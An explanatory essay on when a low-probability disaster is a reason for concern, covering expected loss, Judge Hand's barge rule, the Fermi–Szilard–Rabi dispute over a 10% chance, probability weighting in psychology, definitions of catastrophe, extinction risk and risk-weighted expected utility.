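# Luck, Lotteries and Catastrophe: When a Low-Probability Risk Is a Reason for Concern

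## What it means to say that a disaster is not guaranteed

In everyday speech, a risk is a situation in which something bad may happen but is not certain to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) starts with this loose sense, then lists five narrower ones that specialists use. Nearly all the disasters people argue about in advance are risks in the everyday sense. Nobody can be certain that a particular dam will burst or that a new drug will kill, so the people who decide whether to build the dam or sell the drug need a way to reason about harms that may never happen.

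Outside the specialist literature, people often dismiss a risk with one of two short arguments. In the argument from no guarantee, they reason that a disaster is not a serious concern because it is not certain to happen. In the good-luck argument, they reason that it is acceptable to proceed because things may turn out well by chance.

Practically every bridge is "not certain to collapse," whether its chance of collapsing is 99% or one in a billion. Saying this about a bridge with a cracked girder therefore doesn't tell us how likely it is to collapse. Safety can't be guaranteed either. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) point out in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* that safeguards can make a risk as small as anyone likes but can never bring it to zero. Anyone who waits for a guarantee of disaster or of safety will wait forever, so people have to decide on some other basis.

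### Four separate questions

Someone who wants to know whether to worry about a disaster has four things to find out:

1. Is the disaster possible?
2. How probable is it?
3. How bad would it be?
4. What would it cost to avoid?

The argument from no guarantee covers only the first of these, that the disaster is possible but not certain, yet its conclusion depends on the other three. The good-luck argument has the same flaw, applied to the happy outcome. Possibility does not come in degrees, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) raises against an old attempt to define probability by counting "equally possible" cases. Probability, badness and cost do come in degrees, and calling a disaster possible does not establish what those degrees are. Whether the lack of a guarantee ever carries any weight, given those degrees, is a larger question.

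Risk analysts have long divided the problem in roughly this way. For Kaplan and Garrick, analyzing a risk means answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They insist that nobody can call a risk acceptable without also considering the costs and benefits of the alternatives. On their view, a rational person would accept a risk only in return for something. It is unacceptable to leave a risk alone if spending a little would reduce it, but a much larger risk may be acceptable if it comes with a large enough benefit.

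An American court had considered probability, badness and cost together more than thirty years earlier, in a case about a barge. On January 4, 1944, a tug's crew was moving barges among the crowded piers on the Manhattan side of the North River. Two men from the tug checked the ropes that held one group of barges, found them satisfactory, and cast off a line that ran to the next group. Shortly afterwards the ropes gave way and six barges drifted off together. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat. But the man responsible for looking after the barge had left the evening before, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and she sank with her cargo of flour.

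Had the barge's owner been careless in leaving her unattended? Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, answered that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability $P$ that the barge will break away, the gravity $L$ of the resulting injury, and the burden $B$ of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for failing to take the precaution if

$$B < P \times L.$$

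No barge is certain to break away on a given afternoon, and Hand's rule does not require certainty. He also took the burden of the precaution seriously, writing that the barge must not be the bargee's prison and that the man must go ashore at times. He put no figures on the three quantities. Still, the short January days and the wartime bustle of the harbor made it quite foreseeable that others would work hastily, and the court thought it fair to require a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight unless he had some excuse. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

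### Credence and chance

"How probable is it?" can mean two different things. Sometimes it is a question about a person's credence, which is their degree of confidence in a claim on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Kaplan and Garrick offer a simple way to calibrate this scale. Suppose a basket holds a thousand well-mixed coupons, numbered 1 to 1,000, and you draw one blindfolded. Your degree of confidence that its number will be 632 or lower is a credence of 0.632. If a friend then says that her credence in a horse's winning tomorrow is 0.632, you know how confident she is, although the race will happen only once. Philosophers have often used betting for the same purpose, treating your credence in a claim as the price, as a fraction of the prize, at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it.

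Objective chance, by contrast, does not depend on what anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on probability gives the example of a radium atom, which has a roughly 0.0004 chance of decaying within a year. It would have that chance even if physicists had never existed. Philosophers disagree about what chances are, and some doubt that we need both notions, but your credence should usually match the chance if you know it. If all you know about a coin is that its chance of landing heads is one half, your credence in heads should also be one half. The philosopher David Lewis called this the Principal Principle. It does not apply to somebody who has already seen the coin land heads, who should be certain of heads whatever the chance was beforehand.

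In everyday arguments about disaster, people usually have to rely on credence, because few of the things they worry about have a known chance of happening. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, the only clear-cut cases of known probabilities seem to be textbook ones, with dice or coins that everybody supposes to be fair. A person who says "there's a 10% chance the roof will leak this winter" is reporting a judgment from evidence, and could be wrong. Kaplan and Garrick think that when data run short, probability is all anyone has left to use, so they reject the view that one shouldn't talk about probability without good data.

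### Severity and expected loss

Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened, whatever its probability. Analysts of accidents often measure it in deaths, but they can also use money, injuries or ruined land. A meteor landing on a packed stadium would be extremely severe, however unlikely it is.

Expected loss combines the two. Take each possible outcome, multiply its probability by its severity, and add up the results:

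$$\text{expected loss} = p_1 s_1 + p_2 s_2 + \dots + p_n s_n$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability of the first outcome, $s_1$ is its severity, and so on through all $n$ of them. Suppose that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing while 200 people are on it, and that a collapse would kill them all. There are two outcomes to consider. With probability 0.01 the bridge falls and 200 people die; with probability 0.99 it holds and nobody does. So the expected loss is

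$$(0.01 \times 200) + (0.99 \times 0) = 2 \text{ lives}.$$

The name is a little misleading, because the figure is an average, and in fact either 200 people will die or none will. Across a thousand such bridges, if they fall independently of one another, about ten would collapse and about 2,000 people would die, or two per bridge. The period the probability covers also matters, since a 1% chance per crossing is very different from a 1% chance per century. Engineers therefore usually state the probability per unit of time, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains, and if they measure the damage in money, the risk is in euros per year.

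Many professionals use "risk" to mean expected loss. The usage entered risk analysis with an influential American study of reactor safety in 1975, and *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* describes it as the standard meaning in the profession. Kaplan and Garrick would rather call risk "probability and consequence" than "probability times consequence", because multiplying discards information. A 1% chance of 200 deaths and a certainty of two deaths are different situations with the same expected loss. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, likewise treats a risk as a pair, a probability together with an undesirable outcome. Kaplan and Garrick's objection is fair, and there is a real dispute over whether the two situations call for the same response. But expected loss is still useful. A 1% chance of collapse under 200 people has a hundred times the expected loss of a 1%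 chance under two, and somebody who says only "it probably won't fall" misses that difference.

Expected loss should also be worked out before the event, a point the good-luck argument tends to obscure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk describes a bridge that has to carry one very heavy load and has a 50% risk of falling unless somebody reinforces it. The people in charge decide not to reinforce it, and the load crosses without damaging the bridge. According to one version of utilitarianism, whether a gamble was right depends on its actual outcome, so their decision was right. Most people find that hard to accept. There was an even chance of losing the bridge when the decision was made, and the good outcome doesn't change that.

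### Two outcomes with one chance in six

In a round of Russian roulette, a player puts one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at his head and pulls the trigger. Stefánsson uses the game as his example of a risk whose probability and bad outcome are both known. The player has a one in six chance of dying, or about 17%. Anyone predicting the result should therefore say that he will live, and an onlooker who told him "you're not certain to die" would be correct.

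It would still be insane for anyone who wants to go on living to play. Death is improbable, in the sense that it is much less likely than survival, but its probability is far from tiny. The player could lose his life, and he loses nothing by putting the gun down. He therefore has an overwhelming reason not to pull the trigger, even if he doesn't believe that the gun will fire.

Suppose that a stall at a fair sells tickets for ten cents, and one ticket in six wins a chocolate bar worth fifty cents. Winning is exactly as probable as dying in the round of roulette, but you can reasonably ignore the stall. If you bought a ticket and misplaced it before the draw, you would lose about eight cents' worth of chocolate on average. Since the probability is the same in both cases, something else must explain why one chance in six is decisive with the gun and negligible with the ticket.

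Severity alone doesn't determine whether a risk is acceptable either. Stefánsson points out that people will cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill they have dropped, despite some risk of being run over. Being killed by a car is about as bad as being killed by a revolver, but the probability is so much lower that people accept the risk for ten dollars and don't seem foolish to do so.

### Fair draws, ignorance and things people can change

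Talk of luck suggests a lottery. In a fair lottery with $n$ tickets, each ticket has a $1/n$ chance of winning. Once sales have closed, a ticket-holder can't improve her chance by studying the tickets or being careful with hers. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* observes that most events are different because they depend on a more complex set of circumstances.

Sometimes a probability reflects ignorance about something that is already settled. For example, a wall that someone is about to drill into may contain asbestos. The asbestos is either there or it isn't, and no random draw will decide which. "A one in ten chance of asbestos" describes the driller's evidence, and a laboratory test could move the figure close to 0 or 1 in an afternoon.

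Writers on risk disagree about how to describe such cases. Kaplan and Garrick recall that some people put a rattlesnake in a Los Angeles man's mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach in for his letters, he would have said no, but anyone who knew about the snake would have said yes. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that risk is relative to the observer, and that "absolute risk" always turns out to be somebody else's perceived risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk follows ordinary usage and gives the word a more objective meaning. A woman who doesn't know whether a grass snake is poisonous is uncertain, but she runs no risk of poisoning, because grass snakes have no poison. Either usage works for practical purposes, as long as nobody infers "there is no danger" from "I know of no danger", as the man with the mailbox would have done.

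Other probabilities depend on what people do. The ocean endangers anyone who crosses it, but Kaplan and Garrick note that the risk is great in a rowboat and small in the *Queen Elizabeth*. Knowledge can also be a safeguard. A hole in the road around the corner is less of a risk to a driver who knows about it, because he slows down. In the barge case, Hand observed that the danger was greater when a storm threatened or when other crews were constantly moving barges. An owner can't prevent a storm, but he can keep a man aboard when he sees one coming.

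Attitudes can change the odds too, sometimes for the worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on probability mentions a person who makes a high-stakes bet that he will sleep well tonight, then lies awake because of it. Reassurance could have a similar effect. If a crew hears often enough that the ropes aren't certain to fail, it may stop checking them, which makes them more likely to fail.

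The same probability can describe different kinds of risk. The 1% for the bridge with 200 people on it could come from a design flaw that leaves one bridge in a hundred with a cracked girder that will certainly give way, while the other ninety-nine are sound. Or every bridge of the design could be alike, each with a 1% chance of meeting a gust strong enough to bring it down. In both cases, a person who knows only the design should have a credence of 0.01 in collapse, and the expected loss is two lives. But in the first case, an inspector can find the cracked bridge and the owner can close it. In the second, there is no defective bridge to find, so the owner would have to add steel or keep people off the bridge in high winds.

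## Does the absence of a guarantee remove the reason for concern?

With its missing step filled in, the argument from no guarantee runs like this:

1. This disaster is not certain to happen.
2. Only disasters that are certain to happen are serious concerns.
3. So this disaster is not a serious concern.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 1 is true of nearly every disaster that anyone could name in advance, so whether the argument is sound depends on premise 2. People seldom state premise 2 explicitly, probably because it sounds absurd when stated.

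Families buy fire insurance even though they don't expect a fire. If premise 2 were true, only those whose houses were certain to burn would have a reason to buy it. Drivers likewise wear seat belts on trips that will almost certainly end without a crash. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that one person in fifty dies during a certain operation. The patient will very likely survive, but he should still ask what the operation is for. He might refuse the risk to straighten his nose but accept it to repair a failing heart valve, and accepting it wouldn't mean he thought it wasn't serious.

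Anyone who followed Premise 2 would also wait for certainty, and so start worrying too late for the worry to be useful. A cracked dam, for example, may become certain to burst only when the crack has spread so far that no engineer can repair it.

The lack of a guarantee refutes the claim that the dam is bound to burst. It also makes the expected loss lower than it would be if the burst were certain, though nobody can tell how much lower from the words "not certain".

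### "But there's still a chance, right?"

In *But There's Still a Chance, Right?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about rationality and AI, recounts a conversation with a man who said he didn't believe in evolution. Yudkowsky replied that humans and chimpanzees share 98% of their DNA, and said that this settled the matter. The man suggested that the similarity might be a coincidence. Yudkowsky said the odds against that were something like two to the power of 750 million to one, a number with about 226 million digits. The man answered that there was still a chance.

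Yudkowsky was struck by how the man sorted arguments into certain and uncertain ones. The man would have felt obliged to give up his belief if an argument had shown that the chance of coincidence was zero, but he felt free to keep it because the argument showed only that the chance was unimaginably small. Yudkowsky asks why, if someone is going to ignore the evidence anyway, it is worse to ignore a proof than to ignore overwhelming odds. He argues that in less comical cases too, a person who can't dismiss a probability of one in a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) just because he wants to can't dismiss a probability of 0.9 for that reason either.

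Yudkowsky also admits that he didn't completely win the argument. He doesn't remember where he got the figure, and he hadn't asked how often people who quote such odds turn out to be wrong. They have surely been wrong more often than once in two to the power of 750 million times. The estimate of shared DNA later fell from 98% to 95%, and even that may cover only the known genes. So the man was right that there was a chance, and it was larger than Yudkowsky had told him, because Yudkowsky's argument might have contained a mistake, but it was still far too small to support the man's belief.

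Not everyone who points out that a disaster isn't guaranteed is making as bad a mistake as the man in the story. Someone who ignores a 1% risk of a flood is relying on a 99% chance of staying dry, while the man was relying on almost no chance. But neither has asked whether the chance he is relying on is large enough for what he wants to do.

Frightened people can make the same mistake in the opposite direction, treating any remaining chance of harm as a reason for alarm because nobody can prove that the harm won't happen. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) opens an article with a remark by John Weingart, who wrote a book about waste, that people predisposed to worry take no comfort from a harm's being unlikely. They want proof that it is impossible, which nobody can supply. A parent who keeps a child indoors because nobody can prove that a meteorite won't hit the garden has accepted that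 only what is certainly safe is safe enough. This is much like premise 2, with safety in place of disaster. Anyone who accepted both premises would have to say that the garden is dangerous and also not a serious concern.

### Likely harms, demonstrated harms and the burden of proof

A sensible person who says "but it isn't certain" probably has something better than premise 2 in mind, perhaps that only harms more probable than not are worth worrying about. This is a reasonable rule for predicting what will happen, but a bad one for deciding what to prepare for, since it implies that the Russian roulette player shouldn't worry about his one-in-six chance of being shot. It also fails when someone faces several risks. If a firm faces six independent threats, each with a 40% chance of bankrupting it this year, the rule implies that its directors should ignore every one of them. Yet the chance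 that the firm escapes all six is $0.6^6$, or about 5%, so it is about 95% likely to go bankrupt. A much lower threshold, such as one in a million, is more plausible, but whether any threshold can be defended is a separate problem.

Or he may mean that nobody has to worry about a danger until experiment or experience has shown that it is real. There is some sense in this, because people can imagine disasters much faster than anyone can investigate them. But a lack of evidence counts against a danger only if we would have expected to find evidence had the danger been real.

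Suppose you think that a bridge is as likely as not to have a cracked girder. An inspector checks it with equipment that detects nine cracks in ten and never gives a false alarm, and he finds nothing. By Bayes' theorem, your credence that there is a crack should now be

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{(0.5 \times 0.1) + (0.5 \times 1)} \approx 0.09.$$

Your credence that the bridge is cracked drops from 50% to about 9% if an inspection finds no crack, but it should stay at 50% if nobody has inspected the bridge. "Nobody has demonstrated a crack" is true in both cases, so a driver who hears only that sentence can't tell whether the bridge has been inspected.

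The premise is strongest as a claim about the burden of proof. Precautions cost money and sometimes create dangers of their own, so it seems fair that anyone who demands a costly one should have to justify it. I accept that a person who wants to close a bridge should have some evidence that it is unsafe.

But if he has to prove that the bridge will certainly fall, that requirement restates premise 2. If he has to prove that the precaution costs less than the expected loss it would prevent, the standard is something like Judge Hand's rule in the barge case, and he can meet it with a probability of 10% or 1% if the loss is great enough. He also needs less evidence to justify a cheap precaution than an expensive one, so evidence that justifies sending an inspector for an afternoon may not justify closing the bridge for a year.

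A burden of proof is also only a rule for deciding which side wins when the evidence is inconclusive. Jurors who acquit a man for lack of proof don't have to believe he is innocent, and they may still choose not to trust him. A city council may reasonably refuse to pay for a new bridge until someone produces better evidence, but its refusal doesn't affect how safe the old bridge is.

### Fermi's ten per cent

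A disagreement among physicists in New York in early 1939 involved all three of these ideas. The fullest first-hand account is Leo Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), which his editors transcribed from tapes made around 1960. It is one participant's memory of a conversation some twenty years earlier, so the exact words may not be reliable.

Szilard had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since September 1933, when he read that Ernest Rutherford had called the large-scale release of atomic energy moonshine. While crossing a London street, he realized that if a neutron split an atom and released two more neutrons, those two could split further atoms, and a large enough mass of the right element would sustain the process. He had read an H. G. Wells novel about atomic bombs and knew his idea might lead to them. When he patented it, he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep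 it secret.

In January 1939, Szilard heard that Otto Hahn had found that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron. He expected the fragments to give off neutrons, and he wanted to keep any such discovery from the Germans. He meant to speak to Enrico Fermi at once, but he went out in the rain without overshoes and spent a week or more in bed with a fever. By the time he recovered, Fermi had thought of the chain reaction too and had discussed it at a private meeting in Washington. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to tell Fermi that these things ought to stay secret.

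A few days later, Rabi reported that Fermi's answer had been "Nuts!" Rabi didn't know why, so the two of them went to ask Fermi. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that uranium gave off neutrons when it split, in which case a chain reaction could be made. Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it." He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor told him he had a remote possibility of dying, and it was ten per cent, he would get excited about it.

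Fermi's 10% was the chance of neutrons and a chain reaction, not the chance that anybody would die. Somebody would still have had to build a bomb and use it. But Rabi's reply still holds, because the possible loss was enormous and the first step took little money or time. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew and rented a gram of radium. On March 3, he and Walter Zinn needed only an afternoon to see the neutrons. Fermi also found them, using an experiment of a different design.

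Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative but disagreed about what that meant. Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the reaction would work and taking every precaution. If Szilard was wrong, some physicists would have delayed a few papers for nothing, but if Fermi was wrong, their papers might have helped Germany build a bomb. That asymmetry favors Szilard, although secrecy would have worked only if physicists elsewhere also kept quiet. After Frédéric Joliot's group in France published, Fermi insisted that holding back made no sense, and the head of Columbia's physics department decided to publish.

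Rabi's moral was that whether a chance counts as remote depends on what is at stake. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, draws the different moral that Fermi's number was too low. He knows of no physical reason to think a chain reaction improbable, and he regards it as the natural projection from what physicists already knew. Nobody had demonstrated one yet, but that was to be expected so early on, even if chain reactions were possible. He also suspects that Fermi would have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's answer. Yudkowsky admits that this suspicion may be unkind, and he has no direct evidence for it. Still, people can escape an argument about expected loss by making up a smaller probability.

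Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online companion to their book about AI, likewise deny that every remote possibility of death deserves attention. They think 10% isn't remote, and they read the story as a warning about experts' first intuitions. They also write that Fermi lost the argument about publication, but this doesn't fit Szilard's account of the spring of 1939.

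Fermi's defenders can reply that his 10% estimate was reasonable at the time. Herbert Anderson, who worked with him, later wrote that nothing then known guaranteed that fission would release neutrons. The outcome doesn't prove that the estimate was too low either, since about one in ten of the events that a good forecaster considers 10% likely should happen. Fermi was wrong about chain reactions, but Yudkowsky and Soares are too quick to conclude from this that his reasons were bad.

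Hindsight also affects which stories people tell. Szilard's first candidate for a chain reaction was beryllium, which looked as if it might work only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He later investigated indium, which also failed, and on December 21, 1938, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he couldn't make the process work. A physicist who had given beryllium a 10% chance would have looked wise, but nobody retells that story. Yudkowsky is right that Szilard and Rabi saw the logic of the uranium case in advance, but Szilard had also seen the logic of the beryllium case in advance.

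Rabi's moral is the safest of these because it doesn't depend on how the experiment turned out. Even if uranium had released no neutrons, a 10% chance would have justified spending an afternoon testing it with a gram of radium.

### Why people round small chances up or down

Fermi was unconcerned by the same 10% chance that alarmed Rabi. Psychologists have found both reactions to small chances, but the best-known theory, prospect theory, mainly predicts alarm. In this theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people choosing between gambles multiply the value of each outcome by a "decision weight" instead of its probability. Psychologists infer these weights from people's choices, and the weights don't measure beliefs, so a person may know that a chance is 1% and still choose as if it were larger.

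In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman proposed this formula for the weight $w$ of a probability $p$:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

If the exponent $\gamma$ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median exponent of 0.69 for losses. With that exponent, a 1% chance of a loss has a weight of about 4%, a 10% chance about 17%, and a 50% chance about 45%.

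The curve is steepest at both ends. Raising a probability from 50% to 51% adds only about 0.6 percentage points to the weight, but raising it from 0 to 1% adds about 4, and raising it from 99% to certainty adds more than 5. This may help explain why a guarantee matters so much to people. A disaster feels considerably less pressing when it goes from certain to 99% likely, although the expected loss falls by only 1%.

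Emotion may make people even less sensitive to differences in probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid an experiment with either a 1% or a 99% chance of a bad outcome. The outcome was losing $20 for some people and an electric shock for others. People would pay about 18 times as much to avoid the higher chance of losing $20. To avoid the shock, the median person would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%, which is less than one and a half times as much.

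Sunstein named this tendency in *Probability Neglect*. He argues that when a risk stirs strong emotions, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is. He sees this pattern in public reactions to abandoned waste dumps and anthrax.

People may treat the probability of a real shock more like the probability of losing money than these prices suggest. In *A shocking experiment*, Gregory Berns, Monica Capra and colleagues (2007) had 37 people choose between a stronger, less likely shock and a weaker, more likely one, then delivered the shocks to their feet. The median exponent was 0.685, almost exactly the figure for hypothetical losses of money. However, the smallest probability they used was one in six, so the result doesn't show how people treat a 1% chance of something frightening.

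A curve fitted to a typical person can also hide opposite reactions among people. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, with probabilities of loss from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of four cents. The split appeared again when the loss was $40, and 50 rounds of experience didn't eliminate it. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment with much larger sums, in which many people likewise would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts.

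Some people may bid nothing because they never find out the odds. According to Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, finding out how likely a rare event is takes time and effort, and people may not bother if they suspect the chance is small. Yudkowsky suggests that people can write down a tiny number but can't have a feeling to match it, because a feeling that small wouldn't register. If he is right, someone facing a very small chance tends to feel either nothing or too much, which would fit the split in the bids.

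How people learn about the chance also matters. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half read a description of the odds. The others saw two unlabeled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its results before choosing. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, which has a slightly larger expected loss of 3.2. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by sampling.

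The samplers typically pressed the buttons only 15 times in total for each problem, and across the six problems 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw that loss less often than expected chose to gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent results also influenced the samplers more than earlier ones, and rare events were unlikely to be among the recent results.

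Critics have suggested that sampling error explains the whole difference, since the students may have responded sensibly to results that happened to contain too few losses. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even when sampling error is accounted for. Under either explanation, someone deciding whether to take a precaution faces a similar danger, because a short run of experience will usually make a rare disaster seem less of a threat than it is.

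Hertwig and colleagues use vaccination to show how two informed people can disagree about a risk. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has seizures after a certain vaccine, and gives that possibility a lot of weight. The family's doctor knows the same figure but has vaccinated many children and probably never seen it happen.

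## Weighing the chance of a disaster against its size

To settle their disagreement, the parent and the doctor need to know, besides the figure of one in 14,000, how much harm the seizures do, how likely the child is to catch the disease without the vaccine, and how bad the disease is. Depending on the answers, the same chance could matter a great deal or hardly at all, as with the one-in-six chance in the revolver and chocolate bar examples.

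Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, adapts a medical example in which the choice that will probably turn out best is the wrong one. A doctor can treat a patient's moderate acne with one of two drugs. Drug A will relieve the acne but not cure it. Drug B has a 90% chance of curing it and a 10% chance of killing the patient. The doctor should prescribe Drug A, even though Drug B would probably work better.

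Rendall applies the same reasoning to experts who disagree. Suppose one adviser puts the chance that your house will burn down this year at one in 10,000, another puts it at one in 1,000, and you think the first is 60% likely to be right. Insurance costs $200 and would be worth $500,000 to you after a fire. If you relied only on the adviser you trust more, you would value the policy at $50 and not buy it. But you should put the chance of a fire at $(0.6 \times 0.0001) + (0.4 \times 0.001) = 0.00046$, which makes the policy worth $230, so it is worth buying.

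### What a one-in-a-million chance can justify

Suppose that some event has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. Its expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 8{,}000 \text{ lives}.$$

A one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people on Earth amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A government that expected to lose 8,000 people would usually try to prevent it, so such a risk can be a reason for concern even though its probability sounds negligible.

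How much the government should do depends on what else it could do with the money. Suppose it can save one life for every $1 million it spends on safer roads. Then a precaution that removes the risk entirely is worth up to $8 billion, because the same money would save 8,000 people on the roads. A precaution that halves the risk is worth up to $4 billion. By this reckoning, the government shouldn't spend a trillion dollars on removing the risk, because that money would save a million people on the roads.

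The precaution may also be dangerous. If it removes the original risk but has a one-in-four-million chance of causing the same disaster, it adds an expected loss of 2,000 lives. The net saving falls to 6,000 lives, and the most the government should pay falls to $6 billion. If that chance were one in 500,000, the expected loss would be 16,000 lives, and the government should refuse the precaution even if it were free.

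People who oppose a precaution can nearly always imagine a way it could end badly. Rendall repeats one such story, in which cuts in greenhouse gas emissions cause a worldwide depression, militarists come to power, and nuclear war follows. He agrees that this could happen. But scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet and have good evidence that higher concentrations are more dangerous than lower ones, while the story about cuts has no comparable support. Both risks belong in the calculation, but with very different probabilities.

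### What makes a loss catastrophic

A one-in-a-million chance of everyone dying has the same expected loss as the certain death of 8,000 people. Many people still feel that the chance of everyone dying is worse, and several definitions of "catastrophe" are attempts to explain why.

Stefánsson introduces the problem with a train accident at Kaprun in Austria that killed 155 people. The country observed two days of mourning, and the regional governor called the accident a catastrophe. Austria's roads killed 552 people in 2010, and few people would call that a catastrophe. Stefánsson compares three definitions that handle the contrast differently:

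- Martin Peterson counts an outcome as catastrophic if its utility, a number that measures how desirable it is, falls at or below some threshold. Whether 155 road deaths qualify then depends on whether we count them as one outcome. We might do so if they all resulted from a decision to raise the speed limit.
- Ralph Keeney defines "more catastrophic" for risks. If $p$ is the probability of $k$ deaths, the risk $(p, k)$ is more catastrophic than $(p', k')$ when $pk = p'k'$ and $k > k'$. By this definition, the one-in-a-million chance of eight billion deaths is more catastrophic than 8,000 certain deaths.
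- Richard Posner requires a harm so great and sudden that it seems "discontinuous with the flow of events that preceded it." The train accident arguably fits, and a year of road deaths doesn't.

Keeney's definition is the clearest, but it needs exact probabilities, which nobody has for many of the risks that people call catastrophic. It also leaves open why anyone should mind the concentration of deaths. Stefánsson has an example that helps. Ann and Bob are the only doctors in a remote village that would struggle to attract another. Under one plan, exactly one of them will die. Under the other, there is a 50% chance that both die and a 50% chance that neither does. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but the village can manage with one doctor and can't manage with none. Losing the second doctor does more damage than losing the first, so a count of deaths understates the severity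 of losing both. (Somebody who wants Ann and Bob to share the same fate might still prefer the gamble.)

Extinction is the extreme version of the village's problem. After most disasters, the survivors can rebuild, and outsiders can send doctors and food. Nobody would be left to do either after extinction, and a disaster that left a few survivors permanently impoverished would be nearly as hard to repair.

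People also usually learn from disasters. When an airliner crashes, investigators look for the fault, and airlines can correct it in every other aircraft of the type. A society can therefore get by with trying things and fixing what goes wrong, as long as some people survive each failure. It can't do that with a danger that would kill everyone, so it has to take any precautions before the disaster has ever happened.

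The figure of 8,000 lives leaves out the people who would have lived later. If there would have been 100 billion of them, an arbitrary round number, and each of their lives counts as much as a present one, the expected loss rises to 108,000 lives. Higher guesses about the number of future people make the expected loss astronomically large, which causes difficulties of its own.

Philosophers with "person-affecting" views deny that these missing lives are losses. They argue that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that nothing can be bad for a person who is never born. Jan Narveson said in the 1970s, roughly, that we should favor making people happy but be neutral about making happy people. On this view, extinction would be terrible because eight billion people would die, but not because nobody would come after them.

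In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) recall Derek Parfit's observation that many policies affect who will exist as well as how well people live. If a country ruins its soil, the people living there in two centuries will probably be different people from those who would have been born under a better policy. The policy hasn't made any of them worse off, since they would never have existed without it. Most people still think the country did something wrong, which suggests that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular.

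Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that reducing the risk of extinction is not uniquely cost-effective in standard models of population. None of these disputes affects the original 8,000 lives, because all those people are alive now.

### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

Expected loss is a special case of expected utility, which is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Anyone who maximizes expected utility must place equal value on cutting the risk of catastrophe from 51% to 50% and cutting it from 1% to zero. Stefánsson wonders whether the two cuts are equally valuable.

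Lara Buchak has developed an alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, for people who care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than an average would allow. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, gives the formula. List an option's outcomes from worst to best as $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$, and let $S_i$ be the state of the world that leads to $x_i$. Then

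$$REU = u(x_1) + \sum_{k=2}^{n} r\!\left(\sum_{i=k}^{n} \Pr(S_i)\right)\bigl(u(x_k) - u(x_{k-1})\bigr).$$

The value of a gamble starts with the utility of its worst outcome. Each better outcome adds its improvement in utility over the one just below it, multiplied by $r(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of doing at least that well. The function $r$ describes the person's attitude to risk. It never decreases, and $r(0) = 0$ and $r(1) = 1$. If $r(p) = p$, the result is ordinary expected utility, while a person with $r(p) = p^2$ is risk-averse.

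Suppose you have a 1% chance of losing everything. Let losing everything have a utility of 0 and keeping it a utility of 1. Your expected utility is 0.99. Your risk-weighted expected utility, with $r(p) = p^2$, is

$$0 + 0.99^2 \times (1 - 0) = 0.9801.$$

With this weighting, a 1% chance counts as 0.0199 instead of 0.01, or almost 2%. Reducing the chance from 51% to 50% lowers the weight by only 0.0099, about half as much as reducing it from 1% to zero. A one-in-a-million chance counts as almost exactly two in a million, so a one-in-a-million risk of losing eight billion people counts as much as about 16,000 expected deaths.

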